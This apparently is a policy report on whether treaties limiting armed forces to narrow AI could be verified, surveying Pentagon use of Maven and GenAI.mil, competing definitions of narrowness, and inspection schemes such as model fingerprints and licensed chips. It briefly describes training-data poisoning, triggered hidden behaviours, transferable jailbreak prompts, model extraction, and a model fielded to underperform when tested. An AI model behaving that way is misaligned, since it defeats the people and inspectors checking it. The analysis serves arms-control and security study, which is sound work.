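# Whether narrowness limits on military AI should give way to more verifiable restrictions

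## Narrow and general-purpose AI in military use, and how treaties are checked

A narrowness limit is a proposed arms-control rule that would let armed forces use only narrow AI systems, which are built to do one task or a small, listed set of tasks. Armed forces would have to give up general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, including ones their makers did not plan for. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models.

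No rule limiting military AI to narrow systems is in force. Diplomats have discussed military AI at the United Nations and in talks between the United States and China, but *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, found no global agreement, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks. The debate over narrowness is about what a binding agreement should restrict if states ever negotiate one. The answer depends partly on how AI systems work and partly on the old arms-control problem that a state giving up a weapon wants to know its rival has given it up too.

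### Narrow systems, general-purpose models, weights and compute

The US military runs both narrow and general-purpose AI in one piece of software, the Maven Smart System, which officers use to sort intelligence and choose targets. The clearest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Maven's narrow part includes classifiers that find vehicles and other objects in drone video. To build a classifier, engineers collect many video frames in which people have marked the vehicles, then adjust the program until its markings agree with the human ones. On the analyst's screen, a yellow box appears around each possible target, and the analyst confirms or rejects each target. The program cannot translate a document or plan a supply route, because it accepts only images and produces only labels.

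A large language model is the standard example of a general-purpose model. Its developers train it on web text, books, computer code and other material, and users give it instructions in ordinary language. The same model can draft an operational plan, write software and summarise an intercepted message. It can also use other tools by writing a request, such as a database search, which the surrounding software runs before feeding back the result. A model that works through a job in this way, over many steps, is an AI agent. In Maven, language models answer analysts' questions, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across the thousands of detections that the classifiers produce. CSIS repeats an unnamed official's estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from the classifiers, but nobody has published the measurements behind that estimate.

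Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over a network, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Compute means the processing work needed to train or run a model, or the chips that do that work. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) takes a very large data centre, whereas a vehicle classifier can be small enough to run on a drone.

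Running models at scale also takes a lot of compute. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026 that the department lacks the capacity and needs models of the right size for each job, as Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). A military can therefore have reason to prefer smaller, more specialised models to save compute, whatever any treaty requires.

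### What armed forces field in 2026

American policy conflicts with a narrowness limit. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange deliveries from vendors so that troops could have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

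The 30-day rule is a procurement target, and in practice approval takes longer. ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's list of tools for unclassified work on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that certifying one system for a government network can take twelve to eighteen months, and that in a mid-2026 survey no Pentagon decision-maker reported finishing in under six months. They also describe a presidential memorandum of June 2026 as a second one-month mandate, but the public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets no number of days. It requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay".

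Despite the delays, general-purpose models have spread quickly. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began, many of them on models that military laboratories had built. Officials told Harper that by September 2026, 1.7 million of roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial frontier models, and about half a million used it nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher count from a senior official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

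Much of this is office work, and some of it is shallow. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official complained that twenty minutes with a commercial model at home matched four hours on government systems.

General-purpose models are, however, used in targeting. Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations, uses Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry write that in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms just before the war, and in the months that followed it moved Maven to other suppliers. Users now work with two other general-purpose models, ChatGPT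 and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent and other reporters. NATO (2026) has announced that its own version of Maven became fully operational on 22 June.

A smaller group of firms builds AI specifically for war. Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* profiles several. Smack Technologies, which a former Marine special operator co-founded, has raised $32 million and trains models on combat-relevant data. The company argues that commercial language models cannot work out the timing and geography of a large strike, in which aircraft, sensors and munitions have to arrive in sequence from many places. webAI stresses control over the model, the data and the machines it runs on. IntelliGenesis is working on models that challenge a user's assumptions, because its chief innovation officer thinks the big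 commercial models give answers that people want to hear. The Army has its own effort, Project Aria. An investor in the field said a somewhat weaker model that works on a damaged battlefield network is better than a stronger one in a data centre that troops cannot reach.

Some of these products may be narrow systems, but a model specialized for military use can still be general-purpose. One of Smack's two product lines is meant to work like the familiar chatbots, with training on military intelligence and operators' experience. Other start-ups adapt openly available general-purpose models for classified use.

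Much less is public about China. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a general-purpose model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations without human direction. They also say that Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties commercial AI firms to the armed forces, and that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security organs on request. But in March 2026, Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations and Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military in any way (reported in Desmarais, 2026, *AI on the battlefield*).

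The Xi'an work does not settle this, because it is university research. It shows interest and ability, but not that any Chinese unit has such a model in service. The phrase "in any way" still looks too strong, given how openly Chinese policy aims at AI-enabled forces. For arms control, the imbalance of information matters more than who is right. Outsiders know about American use largely because American officials discuss it at conferences and publish budgets, and a treaty could not count on every party doing the same.

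### The case for purpose-built military models

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the fullest argument against putting commercial general-purpose models into military systems. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a US policy institute, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They focus on intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where they think AI already puts civilians' lives at risk. They use the term "foundation models", which this report treats as general-purpose models.

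The paper's first concern is personal data. Developers train commercial models on material from the open web and data brokers, much of it about identifiable people. Attackers can recover parts of that material by querying a model and studying its answers, without access to the weights. A commercial model can therefore connect ordinary people's data to a target list, and the paper identifies no reliable way to prevent this. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" a person's data have sometimes exposed the data further.

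They also argue that commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack. Since these models learn from the web, an adversary can plant poisoned pages in their training data or instil a hidden behaviour that a trigger later activates. Prompts that defeat one model's safeguards tend to work on others, so tuning a commercial model for military use does not remove this weakness. Engineers of safety-critical systems normally insist on traceability, a record of every component and how it came to be there. Nobody can supply that record for a model that learned from much of the internet and from the ratings of unknown contract workers.

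Another argument for narrow models is that a model tailored to one military purpose does that job better, and that neural networks fail on tasks outside their training data. This argument goes out of date fastest, because developers release better general-purpose models every few months. The arguments about poisoning and traceability do not depend on how skilled the model is.

Khlaaf and colleagues therefore conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models. This is narrower than a case against all general-purpose models, since a defence ministry that trained its own on vetted data would avoid much of the poisoning and traceability problem. The researchers are unenthusiastic about this option because a military-only foundation model would still make errors and leak data through its answers, but they recommend that governments assess it.

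A narrow design does not make a system safe either. The worst harms their paper describes come from Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, Israeli targeting systems that they acknowledge are not foundation models. Kane and Chaudhry recall that in 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries, a mature and narrowly scoped system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. They also cite 2024 tests in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and recognising objects is the narrow part of Maven's work. Narrowness does improve the chance of a meaningful test. A system that does one task and stays fixed can go through trials once, whereas a model that does many tasks and changes every few months needs repeated testing by offices that the Pentagon has been shrinking.

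These reasons concern safety and security and have little to do with treaty design. Khlaaf and colleagues address national policymakers, and their remedies are data protection, traceability requirements and export restrictions on data and models. An army could keep its AI separate from commercial models without asking any rival to do the same, and it would not matter whether a rival could check. Anyone who cites their work to support a narrowness limit still needs a separate argument about verification.

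Khlaaf has since become more sceptical. After the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier-model developers in 2025, she told DefenseScoop that commercial models pose "a much more significant safety and security threat" than purpose-built military ones, and that the department had skipped the testing it normally requires. In March 2026 she told Desmarais that researchers were questioning whether these models could succeed in any military setting. She raised the same worry that month in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), focusing on the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Her concern throughout is whether the systems work and whether an enemy can subvert them.

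### How states check an agreement

Verification is the process by which one state (the inspecting state) judges whether another (the inspected state) is keeping an agreement. In most arms treaties, each party plays both roles. The process has four steps.

1. **Declaration.** The inspected state lists what it has, of which types and where. The list gives the other side something definite to test.
2. **Observation.** The inspecting state gathers evidence and compares it with the list.
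3. **Judgment.** Its officials decide whether a mismatch is a violation, an accident or a misreading. The evidence is seldom complete, so this step is political as well as technical.
4. **Response.** The inspecting state asks for an explanation, complains in public, imposes sanctions, stops complying itself or leaves the treaty.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went through all four. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States used its own intelligence to publicly accuse Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

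States monitor one another mainly through national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are satellites and other intelligence tools that a state uses without the other side's help. The American-Soviet arms agreements of 1972 relied on them alone, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its forces. This worked fairly well for missile silos and submarines, which are large and hard to conceal. On-site inspectors can enter buildings, count objects and read serial numbers, but they need the host's consent and must follow agreed procedures. Inspection is also risky for the host, because the access that proves compliance can reveal military weaknesses. Arms-control scholars call this the transparency-security trade-off.

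Software does not fit this tradition well. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Desmarais that people can see a munition or other physical weapon, but with AI "you don't really see what is being used". A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the machines inside are running a vehicle classifier or a frontier model.

Critics of agreements that would limit militaries to narrow AI argue that states could not verify whether their rivals were complying. They would rather restrict something easier to observe, such as computing power, the places where AI is used, autonomy in lethal decisions, or access to frontier model weights. Defenders reply that imperfect checks can still be useful, because a state tempted to cheat must weigh what it would gain against the chance of being caught and the consequences.

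## What a narrowness limit would have to forbid

Whether a state could verify compliance with a narrowness limit depends on what the limit forbids, and "narrow" has at least four workable meanings. A system can be narrow because of the tasks it can do, because of the data and purpose behind its training, because it was built without a general-purpose model, or because it cannot access a general-purpose model while it runs. If a treaty between two states didn't specify which meaning applied, each could keep a system that the other thought it had given up.

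Civilian AI law is the nearest source of treaty language, but it offers limited help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 52 legal definitions of general-purpose AI and its subtypes in seventeen jurisdictions. Most describe what a model produces, and few capture its generality. 58 percent of the legal instruments regulate general-purpose AI without defining it. Numerical thresholds also differ, so a model can use enough training compute to count as a systemic risk in the European Union and still fall outside South Korea's regulated class.

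Five hypothetical systems, all close to things that armed forces have or could plausibly build, bring out what each definition would do.

1. A target recogniser small enough to run on a drone. Its engineers had a large general-purpose model label several million video frames, then trained a small network to give the same labels. Engineers call this technique, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, distillation.
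2. A drone that follows spoken orders. A small language model on board turns "go round the wood and watch the bridge" into flight commands.
3. A logistics planner. A supply officer fills in a form, the software sends the details to a general-purpose model in a data centre, and the officer gets back a delivery schedule.
4. A swarm controller that steers dozens of armed drones at once. It learned by trial and error in simulated combat, and it outperforms human pilots.
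5. A general-purpose model whose operator has instructed it to do one thing only, such as answer questions about procurement rules.

### Narrow by the tasks a system can do

The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, describes a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A treaty could use the reverse of this description to define a narrow system. Each party would list its military AI systems and the tasks of each one, and would field no system able to do a task not listed for it.

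The drafters would first have to define a single task. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, give the example of a language model that translates posts on a social network. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and the model looks broader or narrower depending on the description. Military systems raise the same problem. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, list eight jobs that AI might do aboard an autonomous combat aircraft, including navigation, saving fuel, choosing targets, timing the release of weapons and assessing the damage afterwards. "Air combat" could therefore count as one task or eight. Drafters would probably do better to specify inputs and outputs ("takes infrared video, returns the position and class of vehicles") than to name missions.

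They would also have to decide whether to count the tasks a system offers or the tasks its model could do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting what outside users can ask for, so they would call a system with a single function specialised even if it had trillions of parameters. By that measure the procurement assistant is narrow. It would be general under a treaty that counts what the model could do, because the same weights could draft a battle plan once someone deleted the instructions. The stricter reading is the sensible one for arms control, since an operator can change an instruction in minutes without touching the hardware.

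The drone raises the same question. The aircraft only flies, but its language model may be able to do much more. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for the AI Act treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and the model can generate language or produce images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. That amount of compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters, and a model on a drone could be above or below the threshold. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission excludes models limited to transcribing speech but takes the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality. A drone that matched transcribed words to a fixed list of commands would therefore more plausibly count as narrow.

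The recogniser, the planner and the swarm controller all pass, provided the treaty lists swarm control as one task. To confirm this, inspectors would have to run the system on inputs they chose and query its model directly, without the screens and filters ordinary users face. Such a test can reveal a forbidden task, but it cannot prove that the system can perform none.

### Narrow by training data and purpose

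California's frontier AI law defines generality by how developers make a model and what they make it for. A "foundation model" under the law is one trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many distinct tasks (*California SB 53 September 2025*, reproduced in AGORA 2025).

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) treat the training method as the most important difference between the two kinds of system. Developers train a task-specific system on labelled examples, as with Maven's classifiers. For a general-purpose language model, they mostly use self-supervision, in which they hide words in ordinary text and train the model to fill them in, with no further task in mind. The researchers concede that this distinction has exceptions. BERT, an older language model, learned by self-supervision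 but does not produce fluent new text, and some developers use self-supervision for systems with a single task.

A treaty on this basis could require each party to train a military system only on data gathered for its declared task, and only towards an objective that measures performance of that task. The swarm controller passes because it was trained only on simulated combat. The recogniser also passes on a literal reading, because its data are drone frames with vehicle labels, even though the labels came from a model trained on much of the web. The planner's own software passes. The procurement assistant and the drone fail, because developers first train even small language models on broad text. An army could make the drone comply by training a command interpreter from scratch on recorded orders, a substitution of the kind a narrowness limit is meant to encourage.

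Here the inspector needs to see the training data and training code, and evidence that they produced the weights in the fielded system. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard identifying the models, data and code as much of the work in verifying almost any rule on AI. One of their sample rules would restrict frontier models that specialise in military work, for instance by limiting weapons data in training. A narrowness limit would do nearly the opposite, allowing weapons data and excluding almost everything else. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. Their proposed checks are for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so they mostly wouldn't cover a small recogniser.

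### Narrow by descent

A descent rule would forbid any military system whose weights derive from a general-purpose model by copying, distillation or fine-tuning (further training on new data). Khlaaf and colleagues suggest insulating military AI from commercial foundation models, which is a similar idea but covers only commercial models. Wang and colleagues give a reason to include fine-tuning. They continue to class a general-purpose model as general-purpose after it is fine-tuned for a single prediction task, because it still relies on the internal representation it built from broad data.

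State lawmakers have drafted clauses of this kind. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, counted any model distilled from a larger frontier model as a frontier model. The legislature removed that clause in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier bill, never enacted, that covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

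The compute thresholds in these rules would not suit a treaty. They cover only modifications large enough to give the modifier new legal duties, whereas a narrowness limit must cover light modifications that leave the parent model's abilities mostly intact. Distilling a small recogniser might take a tiny fraction of the compute used for the large model, so a treaty clause could not set a minimum amount of compute.

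A clause forbidding descent from general-purpose models would need a limit, though. Engineers might use such a model to write the code of a combat simulator or to discard blurred video frames. If that counts as descent, the clause will soon forbid most new military software. Counting only copied weights, fine-tuning and training on a model's outputs keeps the clause manageable. It then forbids the recogniser, the procurement assistant and the drone, assuming the drone's language model is a cut-down general-purpose one. It allows the swarm controller and the planner, which contains no weights from a general-purpose model.

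An inspector would have to trace the weights back to the first training run and see a record of every model used as a teacher. The inspector may not be able to get some of those records. Khlaaf and colleagues describe an attack called model extraction, in which an outsider queries a model and trains a copy on its answers without holding the original weights. An army's recogniser could therefore derive from a foreign company's model that neither the army nor its government ever possessed.

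### Narrow by what the whole system can reach

All three of these definitions would permit the logistics planner, although it relies on a general-purpose model for its reasoning. To forbid it, a treaty has to cover systems as well as models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes this distinction and counts a system as general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model. "Based on" is a little vague for a planner that consults a model running elsewhere. A tighter clause would ban any military AI system that contains, calls or receives output from a general-purpose model, wherever that model runs.

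MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir, shows why the wording of a narrowness limit matters. According to Wood and colleagues, separate vision models track vehicles in the platform's imagery, other software searches text for intelligence, and users can query the whole platform in plain English. An inspector who examined only the vision models would find narrow systems.

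This clause forbids the planner, the drone and the procurement assistant. It allows the recogniser, because the large model stayed in the laboratory, and the swarm controller. To apply it, an inspector would need the full list of software components, the network connections and the logs of their traffic. For equipment in the field, those connections include any radio link it could use later.

The system's boundary is still hard to define. An officer can type a supply problem into a chatbot and copy the answer into a planning tool that isn't connected to any other system. This is routine now that GenAI.mil is so widely used. A treaty would have to either allow people to transfer output by hand or bar military staff from using chatbots, and barring them would be a far larger concession than most discussions of weapons assume.

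### Where the definitions disagree

| System | Tasks | Training data and purpose | Descent | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled target recogniser | Allowed | Allowed, unless the rule counts the large model's data | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Drone with a language model | Depends whether inspectors test the drone or the model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Planner that queries a remote model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
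| Swarm controller | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| General-purpose model with restrictive instructions | Depends whether the rule counts tasks offered or tasks possible | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The swarm controller is the only system that every definition classifies the same way, and it is probably the one that would worry an opposing army most.

Combining the training rule with the reach rule seems to fit the idea of narrowness best. The combined rule forbids the drone, the planner and the restricted model, but allows the recogniser, which takes in images and returns labels just like one trained on human labels. The case for a descent rule is stronger where the concern is poisoning, because a small model can pick up a hidden behaviour from its teacher. To check the combined rule, inspectors would need access to both the training records and the finished system's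 connections, and either can be among the most sensitive things an army has.

### Narrowness, capability, autonomy and origin

Narrow systems can be highly capable, though people often use the word to suggest weakness. Chess programs beat every human player and can do nothing else. Wood and colleagues describe a military test in which the German firm Helsing gave its Centaur software control of a Gripen E fighter, with a human supervisor on board, against a second Gripen flown by a human pilot. Centaur uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward, and Helsing says it can gather decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. The software flew only one aircraft, and the test does not establish that it beats good pilots, but it makes the hypothetical swarm controller seem more plausible.

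Narrow systems can also perform poorly. The algorithm that South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses to capture fixed targets was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon. A general system, such as the language model on the drone, might be mediocre at everything it does.

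Autonomy is also separate from narrowness. It concerns what a machine may do without a person's decision. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone selects its own target after launch, and sea mines explode without anyone choosing the ship, yet neither needs a general-purpose model. GAMECHANGER, by contrast, uses a large language model to search the Pentagon's policy documents, and people then decide what to do with the results.

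Narrowness also does not depend on who built the system. Clearview AI, a private company, built a face-recognition system from some 10 billion images and offered it to Ukraine. The system is commercial but does only one thing, so an army that bought only systems like it would comply with a narrowness limit. A large language model would break the limit even if a defence ministry had trained it itself, because it would still be general-purpose.

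### The harms a narrowness limit covers

The clearest target of a narrowness limit is unplanned behaviour. Wang and colleagues say testers can do more with a task-specific system because they know what it is supposed to achieve, they can bound the inputs it will meet, and other testers can reproduce their results. With a general-purpose model, testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and the scores often poorly predict its performance on a particular job. Confining armed forces to narrow systems would make the tests better match how the systems are used.

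This protection works better against unplanned tasks than against unplanned tactics. The swarm controller will never be able to write an email, but it may fly in ways its designers did not expect. A reinforcement learner can play millions of simulated battles and find tactics that no human would have considered. Wood and colleagues warn that the results can be unpredictable and impossible to explain, especially when many machines act together.

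A narrowness limit is also aimed at the use of one model for many military functions. If the same model sorts intelligence, plans supply and ranks targets, one flaw or intrusion can affect all three. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar point about the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email, in which foreign intruders compromised American institutions. Because Microsoft's services are so closely connected, customers who used only some of them may also have been at risk. Separate narrow systems would contain such failures better, but there would be more systems to maintain.

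The other target is strategic planning, where a model takes a political or military aim and proposes a campaign. General-purpose models are well suited to this because strategy draws on politics, logistics, geography and other fields. NATO has experimented with generative AI that invents diplomatic and hybrid-warfare incidents for its wargames. But strategy software can also be narrow. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Gamebreaker programme in 2020 to train AI on commercial games such as *StarCraft II* and *Command: Modern Operations* and find strategies that upset their balance. A system that plays one wargame could satisfy both the task rule and the training rule. States that want humans to do the strategic planning would have to explicitly exclude it from the list of permitted tasks.

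A narrowness limit would not cover many of the harms that dominate public debate. Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, uses phone records, social media connections and changes of address to give each person a risk score. As publicly described, it performs one task and produces one kind of output, so no definition of narrowness clearly forbids it. The limit would do little about mistaken identity or machines that choose whom to kill, and it would not remove the pressure on commanders to approve strikes at machine speed. A government mainly concerned about any of these problems needs a different or additional rule.

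### Why the rule has to name a type of system

Wood and colleagues argue that "AI" is too broad a word for rules about particular systems, and they support this with a survey of military uses. They divide these uses into eleven functions, from target nomination and swarming to maintenance and paperwork, and describe the techniques, examples and problems of each. The problems differ between functions. Face recognition can misidentify people and be biased, while Primer's software for intercepted speech may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Their table lists no ethical or legal problem for software that predicts when aircraft need repair, but this software can learn from a skewed record because the worst failures often destroy the data along with the aircraft.

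Language processing appears in six of the eleven functions. A ban on general-purpose models throughout "military AI" could therefore apply equally to choosing bombing targets and looking up a travel regulation, which would give states a reason to reject the whole rule to protect the lookup tool. Wood and colleagues accept that a law may need a broad term to mark its outer scope. Within that scope, they propose a template that specifies four things: how engineers designed or trained the system, what it can do, which step of the work it serves, and how people control it.

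A narrowness limit written that way might apply to any model that is trained by self-supervision on broad data and can rank targets or propose courses of action. It would forbid using such a model in any step that leads to a strike, even if an officer approves the result. The limit would cover the language models in Maven but not GAMECHANGER, and the swarm controller would need its own clause. Wang and colleagues would go further and regulate uses and their effects instead of models. They argue that the features all general-purpose models share, such as size and training compute, correspond poorly to particular harms.

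More specific wording also has weaknesses. Wood and colleagues call their taxonomy loose and place Maven under both decision support and intelligence processing. A treaty would therefore need to say which rule governs a system that fits two categories, and the stricter rule is the obvious choice. Specific terms also become outdated quickly. To address this, California's law requires the state's technology department to reassess the main definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

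## The argument that narrowness cannot be verified well enough

Even a carefully worded narrowness limit would require inspectors to check that a rival's armed forces were not using general-purpose models, although the rival's companies and citizens would still use them every day. The argument that inspectors could not do this well enough has five premises.

1. Narrowness is a claim that an ability is absent. Tests can show that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one.
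2. The model that inspectors examine must be the model that soldiers use, and operators can replace software after an inspection.
3. Access deep enough to settle the matter would expose the weapon's weaknesses to a possible enemy.
4. Breakout time is short, because operators can load a general-purpose model quickly.
5. States should not anchor an agreement on a rule they cannot check.

If all five premises hold, an agreement on military AI should be based on a restriction other than narrowness. There is a serious objection to each premise, and some are strong enough to change which systems the argument covers.

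### Proving that an ability is absent

A state can prove that it has an ability by using it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) remark in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. Proving that you have none takes a lot of evidence of different kinds.

Suppose inspectors test whether a military model can draft a battle plan by giving it several hundred planning problems, and it fails them all. That result sets only a lower bound on what the model can do, since users often keep discovering new abilities in a model for months after its release. A state that wanted to cheat might also field a model that underperforms when tested.

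Inspecting a model's internal workings cannot yet settle whether it is narrow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with one under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, a physical reading that any trained expert could check against an agreed standard. AI has no equivalent, because interpretability researchers, who try to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings, do not yet have methods that produce evidence the whole field would accept as conclusive.

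The best reply is that inspectors can rely on more than tests. A target recogniser that takes in an infrared image and returns one of twelve vehicle types cannot output a battle plan, whatever its weights contain. A model's size is also evidence, because small specialised models take several orders of magnitude less compute to train than large models that handle text, images and sound. Harack and colleagues suggest that a treaty could guard against hidden abilities by capping permitted models below the smallest size that could pose a serious threat. And if the treaty defines narrowness by training data and purpose, the inspected state has to prove how it trained the model, rather than prove that the model lacks other abilities.

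This reply works for the recogniser but less well for a drone that carries a small language model, because the model's output is open-ended text and developers keep making small models more capable through distillation. Harack and colleagues think that testing for distillation might be very difficult, and that regulators may do better to assume developers will use it.

Undeclared systems are a separate difficulty. Inspectors can look for them by accounting for an input in limited supply, which for AI would be chips. The more of a country's chips they can match to permitted work, the fewer remain for anything forbidden. This accounting helps less under a narrowness limit, because every civilian chip is allowed to run a general-purpose model.

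### Keeping the inspected model in the weapon

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one. If a permitted weapon differs from a forbidden one only in its software, the state can change the software after inspectors leave, which is far quicker than building another missile or an enrichment plant. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. To see where inspectors might intervene, they divide the life of an AI-enabled weapon into three stages, though they admit this division is highly simplified.

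Inspectors have the most evidence to examine in the development stage, when engineers train and test the model, normally in a data centre. The state can commit in advance to a training plan that lists the data, code and settings, and inspectors can later compare the plan with a record of what the computers did. They can also take a fingerprint of the approved model, a short code that is computed from the weights and changes if anyone alters them.

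The next stage is pairing, in which technicians, perhaps at a different institution, install the model in a device such as a drone. The inspecting state then needs to know that the approved model went into that particular drone. In the last stage, activation, soldiers switch the drone on and use it. This may happen months after pairing, and a technician with a cable could have replaced the model as recently as the night before.

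Harack and colleagues discuss three ways to carry the assurance from development through to activation, and they call all three speculative.

The first is for the device to report the fingerprint of the model it holds, so that inspectors can compare it with the approved one. Inspectors would probably need to handle the device, so the two states would need a neutral place to do it. A readable copy of the model on a drone would be easy to steal, so the device would encrypt the model with its own key. Inspectors could then check the drone, or possibly its wreckage, without reading the model. Harack and colleagues consider this version the least speculative way to prove which model is in a weapon, but they know of no existing hardware or facility that could do it. Their optimistic guess is that building them would take several years of focused effort.

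Another possibility is licensed chips, which would run a model only if they held a valid licence. The inspecting state could see that the licence covered one approved model on one declared chip. Reliable licensing systems were not available when Harack and colleagues wrote. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had swapped the chip.

The most ambitious remedy permanently ties an encrypted model to one device, so that nobody can copy the model to other hardware or run another model on that device. In one design, engineers seal the chip in an enclosure whose tiny physical irregularities serve as the encryption key, so tampering with the enclosure destroys the key. After installing the model, they blow fuses inside the enclosure so that the device can never accept another. It is unclear whether the enclosure would survive normal military use without deforming and disabling the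 weapon. The design also rules out updates, so if an enemy repainted its vehicles, an army would have to replace its recognisers' hardware rather than simply retrain them.

Lamberth and Scharre mention a simpler fix, putting the permitted software in read-only memory or building it into a chip that can do nothing else. Narrow systems suit this better than general-purpose ones because they are small and their task stays the same. A state could therefore give up some updates to be able to prove compliance, which might be acceptable for a missile with a fixed class of targets. Continuous monitoring, in which a device on each weapon alerts inspectors to any software change, would allow updates, but a routine update just before a conflict could look like a violation and make the crisis worse.

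A better objection to the premise is that much of what a narrowness limit would forbid does not happen on weapons. Large language models such as those in Maven need data-centre hardware. If inspected, that hardware could keep a record of every model loaded into its memory, although Harack and colleagues are unsure how well anyone could secure the record. They also propose a timed challenge, in which the inspecting state sends a problem that a chip can solve within about 50 milliseconds only if it already holds the declared model. Loading a model takes at least several seconds, so a chip running something else would answer too late. Cryptographers still have to design a suitable problem, but the principle is promising.

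### What inspectors would learn about the weapon

Almost all these remedies give a foreign government some access to military hardware. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the transparency-security trade-off is the main reason states seldom limit their arms. A state holds back, they argue, because inspectors would learn more than whether it was complying. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, since a state can always reassure its rival by opening its territory.

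Their formal model has two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. A deal has to meet a transparency requirement and a security requirement. Monitoring must make detection likely enough that the first state prefers to comply, and the information it yields must not strengthen the monitoring state so much that it would rather break the deal and use its advantage. Where there are no inspections, and the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence, a deal is possible only if

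δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one period of secret arming produces the weapon, G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose. S is the extra value the deal creates. A cheating state loses its share of S if the weapon appears or if the monitoring state detects the attempt first, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

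Inspections help by raising τ, but they also worsen the inspected state's prospects in a war. If they worsen those prospects enough, no level of access meets both requirements.

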